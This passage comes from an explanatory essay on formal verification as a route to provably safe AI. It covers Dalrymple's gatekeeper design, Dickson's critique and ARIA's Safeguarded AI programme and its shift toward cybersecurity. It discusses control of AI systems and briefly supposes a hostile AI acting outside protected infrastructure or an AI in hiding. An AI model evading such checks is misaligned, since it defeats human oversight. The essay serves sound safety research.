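Proving properties of a large network directly is much harder. Many networks consist of units that pass on a number if it is positive and output zero otherwise. A proof has to account for both cases at every unit, and 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations of cases. Verification tools can rule out many combinations at once, but the networks behind today's language models have vastly more than 300 units.

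The properties that researchers can prove are also limited. Dalrymple and colleagues note that existing methods often apply only to restricted classes of network and typically prove properties of a network's inputs and outputs, such as that a small change to an image never changes the label the network gives it. Dalrymple points out that no property of this kind amounts to physical safety. A hospital robot's camera network could have this property and still consistently mislabel a patient as a curtain.

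Another approach is to replace the network with ordinary code. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes a tool that analysed a small network trained to add numbers and wrote Python code for the algorithm the network had learned. His group then proved in Dafny that the algorithm adds any numbers correctly. Tegmark calls this a toy example. Addition also has an obvious specification, unlike most of what a language model does.

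Checking the output does not always avoid the problem, because the output may itself be a neural network. Dalrymple planned to train neural controllers for tasks such as balancing an electricity grid, and then prove them safe. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of 2026, says that a direct proof that such a controller keeps the grid stable "may not be tractable".

Ammann's alternative is a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but much easier to check. Suppose x is how far the grid's frequency is from its target, and let V(x) = x². If the verifier can show that V never increases from one step to the next for any x between −0.1 and 0.1, then a grid that starts within 0.1 hertz of its target stays within that range forever. A real grid has far more variables and needs a more complicated V, which another AI system can be trained to find. The certificate still relies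 on a model of the grid to predict the next x.

Dalrymple also describes a third method, which leaves the main controller unproved and adds a simple backup. For a robot, the backup might apply the brakes. Before each action, the verifier checks that the robot could still brake safely afterwards. If the check fails or takes too long, the robot brakes at once, which the previous check has shown to be safe. By induction, the robot can always brake safely, whatever the main controller proposes.

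### Levels of world model and specification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would give if it worked.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, so that assumptions about the world stay hidden in the training data |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can look inside |
| 2 | A learned generator of cause-and-effect models, which people test by seeing whether it gives enough weight to known scientific models |
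| 3 | Cause-and-effect models with probabilities, perhaps machine-made, that human experts have audited in full |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification has to hold in every possible world |

A sound abstraction allows every behaviour the detailed model allows, as the simpler heart models in the pacemaker study do. The random heart model comes close to Level 5.

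Dalrymple and colleagues expect hand-built models to reach Level 4 or 5. That seems generous, since the hand-built heart model of 2012 left out the path that carries signals backwards. They doubt that manual modelling can be accurate enough for people, economies and ecosystems, and expect those models to come from machine learning. One system can use models of different levels, with strict models of its own sensors and weaker ones of the society around it.

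Specifications have a similar scale.

| Level | Specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Human judges rate the system by intuition |
| 2 | Rules in ordinary language, which an opaque AI system interprets |
| 3 | Handwritten formulas for a few properties that are easy to formalise |
| 4 | Logical formulas in which neural networks supply the meaning of some human concepts |
| 5 | Formulas that AI systems compose from parts, all of which people have audited |
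| 6 | Handwritten formulas for comprehensive safety properties |
| 7 | A complete account of everything people might want in any context |

This scale mixes how people obtained the specification with how much it covers. The airline agent's rules would count as Level 5 because a language model drafted them and researchers audited them, although they cover only tool calls. The verifier scale has eleven levels, from no guarantee to a proof short enough for a person to read. Fuzzing, which found the fault in Lean's runtime, is at Levels 4 and 5, and strong guarantees start at Level 8.

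The eight applications that Dalrymple and colleagues sketch need world models that vary widely in difficulty. For translating a program from C to Rust, the model covers the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. For a medical diagnosis agent, it covers the human body and the environmental factors that contribute to disease. Of these two models, only the first resembles anything that engineers have built and verified.

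### The case against

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that the required world models are out of reach for nearly all the dangers that matter. Dickson notes that engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory formally checked that the Perseverance Mars lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs, but proved nothing about the physics of landing or defective transistors. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and in one analysis software made up only about a fifth of the risk. Self-driving cars also come without any proof that they will not crash, despite heavy spending by companies.

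Dickson's main example is a DNA synthesis machine that must never produce anything harmful. He argues that precisely predicting what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating the virus and the whole body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating all of them for one year would take nearly a billion billion times as much simulation, even if human cells were as simple as that one.

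A simulation also needs a starting state. Google scientists spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would need 1.4 million petabytes, and the map would show how the cells connect but not what they are doing. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that even perfect physics cannot reveal whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells. In a single sentence, they propose inferring the missing facts from data with a cautious allowance for uncertainty, although Dickson says they propose no solution.

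Some harms are hard to define even with perfect data. A genuine photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context, so a chatbot that never states a falsehood could still spread misinformation. Modelling this harm would also require knowing who will see the photograph.

In the discussion under Dickson's essay, a supporter of verified software makes a similar point about software. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions. But the program could also send a series of ordinary requests to a database elsewhere on the internet that happen to trigger an unknown bug. To rule that out, the specification would have to describe every way the program could harm any other system. This objection is stronger than the one about viruses, because computers are the part of the world that people can model most exactly.

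Dickson adds that a proof about a machine does not show that the buyer's machine is the one in the proof. Somebody would have to inspect its circuits, which a person using a chatbot over the internet can't do. Ammann's thesis still treats this as an unsolved problem.

The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* goes further, saying that the biological proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The speaker favours verified software as an addition to other safety work, but expects that anyone who used it instead of generally capable AI would lose out to competitors. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, holds that the limits are theoretical as well as practical, and reports a proof that even simple forms of an AI checking its own meaning are NP-complete. That result alone should not be very discouraging,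 because planning is at least as hard in the worst case and planners still solve large problems.

### The replies

A world model can be coarse if it is conservative. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people by a set of possible behaviours, all of which the verifier has to consider, instead of predicting what a particular person will do. Suppose a hospital robot moves at no more than 1 metre per second and takes half a second to stop, and people move at no more than 2 metres per second. While the robot brakes, it moves at most half a metre and a person moves at most 1 metre. If it always starts to brake with at least 1.5 metres of clear space around it, it cannot run into anyone, and proving this doesn't require a model of how people think.

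The drawback is that the robot will stand still in a busy corridor. A looser model makes the verifier reject more of the useful actions, and for some questions no loose model is useful. For example, if the model assumes that any unfamiliar DNA sequence could be deadly, the synthesis machine can make only sequences that people already know.

The same idea helps with unknown starting conditions. Dalrymple asks for a guarantee of the form

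for every C in I: P(unsafe outcome, starting from C) ≤ p

where I is a set of plausible starting conditions. Nobody has to measure the exact state of the world, as long as it lies somewhere in I. For a power grid, engineers can draw up such a set from the limits of its equipment. For the cells of a patient, nobody knows how to choose a set that is wide enough to be safe and narrow enough to prove anything.

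Dickson directs much of his criticism at claims of certainty, and Dalrymple and colleagues also accept limits on probability. Society already relies on these. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, they report, and better engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4 percent per decade. But a probability limit has to allow for errors in the model too. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

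(1 − ε)ⁿ

With one step per second and ε at one in a million, this gives about 92 percent for a day. For a year it gives practically zero, so the guarantee is uninformative. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving a system for a limited time and checking it again before it continues. Somebody also has to justify the value of ε, and there is no obvious way to measure it for a model of human society.

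Proponents of the programme also argue, more ambitiously, that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This is plausible, but the AI's knowledge could be as opaque as the rest of the network, and the verifier needs a model that people can audit. The verifier also has to be right about every plan it approves, while an attacker needs only one plan that works.

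The most practical reply to Dickson's objection is to seek a narrower guarantee. A reader's comment on Dickson's essay calls the whole-body simulation a straw man, because Dalrymple and colleagues also propose a synthesiser that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. A machine can reject the sequences on a list without a model of the body. However, another of their examples is an agent that keeps the risk of harmful applications below a set limit for any given sequence, and Dickson's objection still applies to that version.

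In the discussion, Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the paper, also defends the narrower goal. He argues that engineers do not have to verify arbitrary systems because they can design new ones to be verifiable. He aims to make software, cryptography and hardware safe from attacks by AI. Another participant replies that this would help but that a hostile AI could act outside the protected infrastructure. Omohundro agrees that an AI in hiding is potentially a huge problem.

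How much AI will help depends on the task. In 2024, Dickson accepted that AI could help with proofs, but he expected no decisive help with modelling before superintelligence. AI agents have since made proofs much easier to produce. For modelling, Dalrymple and colleagues expect language models to write the world models as programs that people can read. In the PDDL experiments, language models often left out preconditions even in small, closed domains, which supports some of Dickson's caution. But the best systems improved quickly, so the experiments do not support his claim that decisive help will come only with superintelligence.

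### What the British programme planned

The Advanced Research + Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, launched a programme to try the idea in practice, with Dalrymple as its director. ARIA's web page for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*, gives the budget as £59 million.

In the original plan, AI systems would help experts write a world model and a specification, and people would review every change. Other AI systems would train a controller for the task and search for a proof that it was safe. A small, formally verified checker would accept or reject the proof. Dalrymple called this arrangement a gatekeeper.

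The programme aimed to show by its end that a gatekeeper could work in at least one narrow field, such as balancing a power grid, managing supply chains or planning clinical trials, rather than starting with general-purpose agents. The field had to be one that scientists already understood and could measure, and that was not too sensitive to its starting conditions. Ideally, the only difficulty would be the number of components. These criteria exclude most of Dickson's examples, although the list of candidates included weather prediction, which is highly sensitive to starting conditions.

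Dalrymple's larger hope was that rival developers would agree to use gatekeepers. He argued that they might find this in their interest if gatekeepers could make the world safe from rogue AI within 15 years and, in the meantime, deliver more than 5 percent of the value of unrestricted AI.

### The redirection

ARIA had set aside £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning. In November 2025, it cancelled the competition for this funding shortly before applications were due to close. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that commercial models would soon have many of the abilities the programme had meant to fund, and that ARIA would probably have chosen none of the applicants.

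The money went to tools for writing, storing and checking models and proofs. In 2026, ARIA also made cybersecurity the main focus and dropped the second phase of its applications work, which would have funded further projects in physical settings. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director.

Ammann's thesis of May 2026 gives two reasons for the changes. AI had progressed faster than expected, and international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would try to make society more resilient instead. ARIA's web page adds that the original plan assumed high-risk AI might not become openly available, and that this assumption proved false.

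ARIA did not establish whether modelling the physical world works, because it cancelled the phase that would have tested the idea harder. The programme has also not tested the forecast that general AI models will learn to build good world models without special training.

Ammann chose cybersecurity because the need is urgent and the HACMS programme's verified helicopter software had already withstood professional attackers. Dalrymple's leading idea in late 2025 was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which now often communicate over the public internet. Cybersecurity also needs a much smaller world model than a hospital does, though ARIA does not give this as a reason. The proof mostly has to describe software, along with the hardware and a list of what attackers can do.

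Other specialists support this narrower use. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance in a list of needs. More than 20 leaders and experts contributed to the ranking.

On a newer page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA invites teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks each finished system, as in the helicopter tests.

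Work on richer models continues. ARIA lists 22 projects on the mathematical theory of world models and specifications, 15 of them still active. Ammann wants to extend the tools later to medical devices, robots and energy systems. Her aim is more modest for climate science and epidemiology, where verification may only be able to show that a model is consistent, not that it is correct.

### Modelling the supply of medicines

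One of the programme's application projects is on pharmaceutical supply chains. The start-up HASH leads it with computer scientists at Oxford, according to HASH's *Safeguarded AI for Supply Chains* (2025). A supply chain seems to meet Dalrymple's criteria well, because people designed it and companies already record much of what happens in it.

Even so, the team had to ask many people how it works. *AI Adoption in Biopharmaceutical Supply Chains* (Pickering, 2025) reports that the team had interviewed more than 35 practitioners by April 2025, and the total later passed 80. The team also used the interviews to find out where companies would want to use AI, so these numbers don't measure the effort of modelling alone.

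A scenario from Ink & Switch shows why the model has to be broad. Demand for a vaccine surges during a pandemic, while a factory is short of staff and refrigerated transport is scarce. Planners have to decide what each site produces and which shipments to reroute, and a sensible choice in one place can cause a shortage several stages later.

Suppose a cold store is full, with 60 pallets of insulin and 40 of vaccine. A plan that brings in 30 more pallets of vaccine meets a rise in demand for vaccine but displaces half the insulin. If the model covers only vaccines, the plan will pass verification. To prevent this, the modeller has to include every product that competes for the same space, and then the factories, staff and transport those products depend on.

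ARIA reports that the team has built a library and mathematical models of supply-chain processes and identified the most promising uses. HASH also created artificial supply-chain data for experiments and is piloting uses with ARIA. The team is working with industrial partners, but ARIA mentions no controller in operation, proved limit on the risk of a shortage, or measured savings in its account of the project. Projects from the first phase may run to their planned end, and ARIA is considering extensions for a few of them.
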